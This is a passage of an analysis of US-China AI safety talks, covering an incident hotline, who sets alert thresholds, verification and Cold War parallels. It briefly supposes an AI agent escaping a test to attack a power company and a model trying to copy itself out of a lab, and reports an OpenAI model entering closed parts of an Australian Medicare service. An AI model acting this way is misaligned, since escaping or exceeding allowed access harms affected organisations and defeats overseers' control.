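The questions left blank in the last row were still unanswered on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent leads the American side, but Huxiu reports that China had not made clear who would respond on its side.

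Whether a hotline works can depend on its staffing. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, its defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call, although the equipment was working. An AI incident could spread through computer networks in minutes, so the channel would need people on duty who could reply without first asking the country's leaders. In September the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which would help if the incident involved a weapon.

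The trigger for an alert is harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. Before the summit the United States proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident meets that standard, and that China did not want the United States to set the standard alone. If an American company's agent broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese power company, both governments would want an alert. A model that tried to copy itself out of a laboratory and failed would be a much harder case. The attempt would be valuable evidence about loss of control, but no foreign victim would demand an explanation, and the government reporting it would be admitting that one of its best companies had a problem.

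A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). China has reason to doubt that it would hear sooner than a US ally did. The channel would work much better if both countries required their companies to report such incidents to their own governments within hours.

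The government that receives an alert then has to decide whether to believe it. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government could also mistake an attack for an accident, because a state could launch a cyberattack and blame a runaway model. The 1971 agreement reduced a similar problem by requiring the weapon's owner to act. An equivalent rule for AI could require the government that sent the alert to shut down the model and share enough technical records for the other side to confirm what had happened.

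### Whether the talks restrain the race

Nothing the two governments have published would delay a training run. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks for Washington, helped write the US rule on renting chips, which was issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On the day he met Xi, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could make the same argument for catching up, and if both governments believe it, neither has a reason to slow down.

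Bessent said competition had "nothing to do with" the agreement on military AI, and in a speech on 10 November he urged both countries to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. China has also kept talking despite disputes. It attended the September talks less than two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Xi still met Trump after the chip rule. The talks have continued through these disputes, so they may also continue through the next one, but they have lasted partly by avoiding the issues the two countries are competing over.

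Supporters expect the talks to lead to more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts found no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold it back.

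The Cold War gives this hope only limited support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, less than two months after they agreed to set up the hotline, but they had been negotiating the ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting the ban and the hotline. They did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972. The hotline was well worth setting up because it made an accidental war less likely, but the arms race continued, and by the mid-1980s the Soviet nuclear stockpile was about ten times as large as in 1963.

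The incident channel could do the same for AI, preventing a war over a runaway agent or a chatbot's mistake even if both countries kept racing. It would do less to persuade either government that the other would hold back, since a country can be honest about accidents while training models as fast as it can.

Exchanges on testing are more promising as preparation for limits. If American and Chinese specialists agreed on how to measure a model's ability to hack or to do AI research, a later agreement could use the same tests to set its threshold. They could begin with models already public, which would reveal few secrets. But so far only Bessent's account of the agenda includes testing, and there is no public sign that the specialists have met.

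Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade could easily take up most of the meeting, because they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. But they could also name the officials who will answer an AI alert and set a date for a test message, without giving up anything in the AI race.
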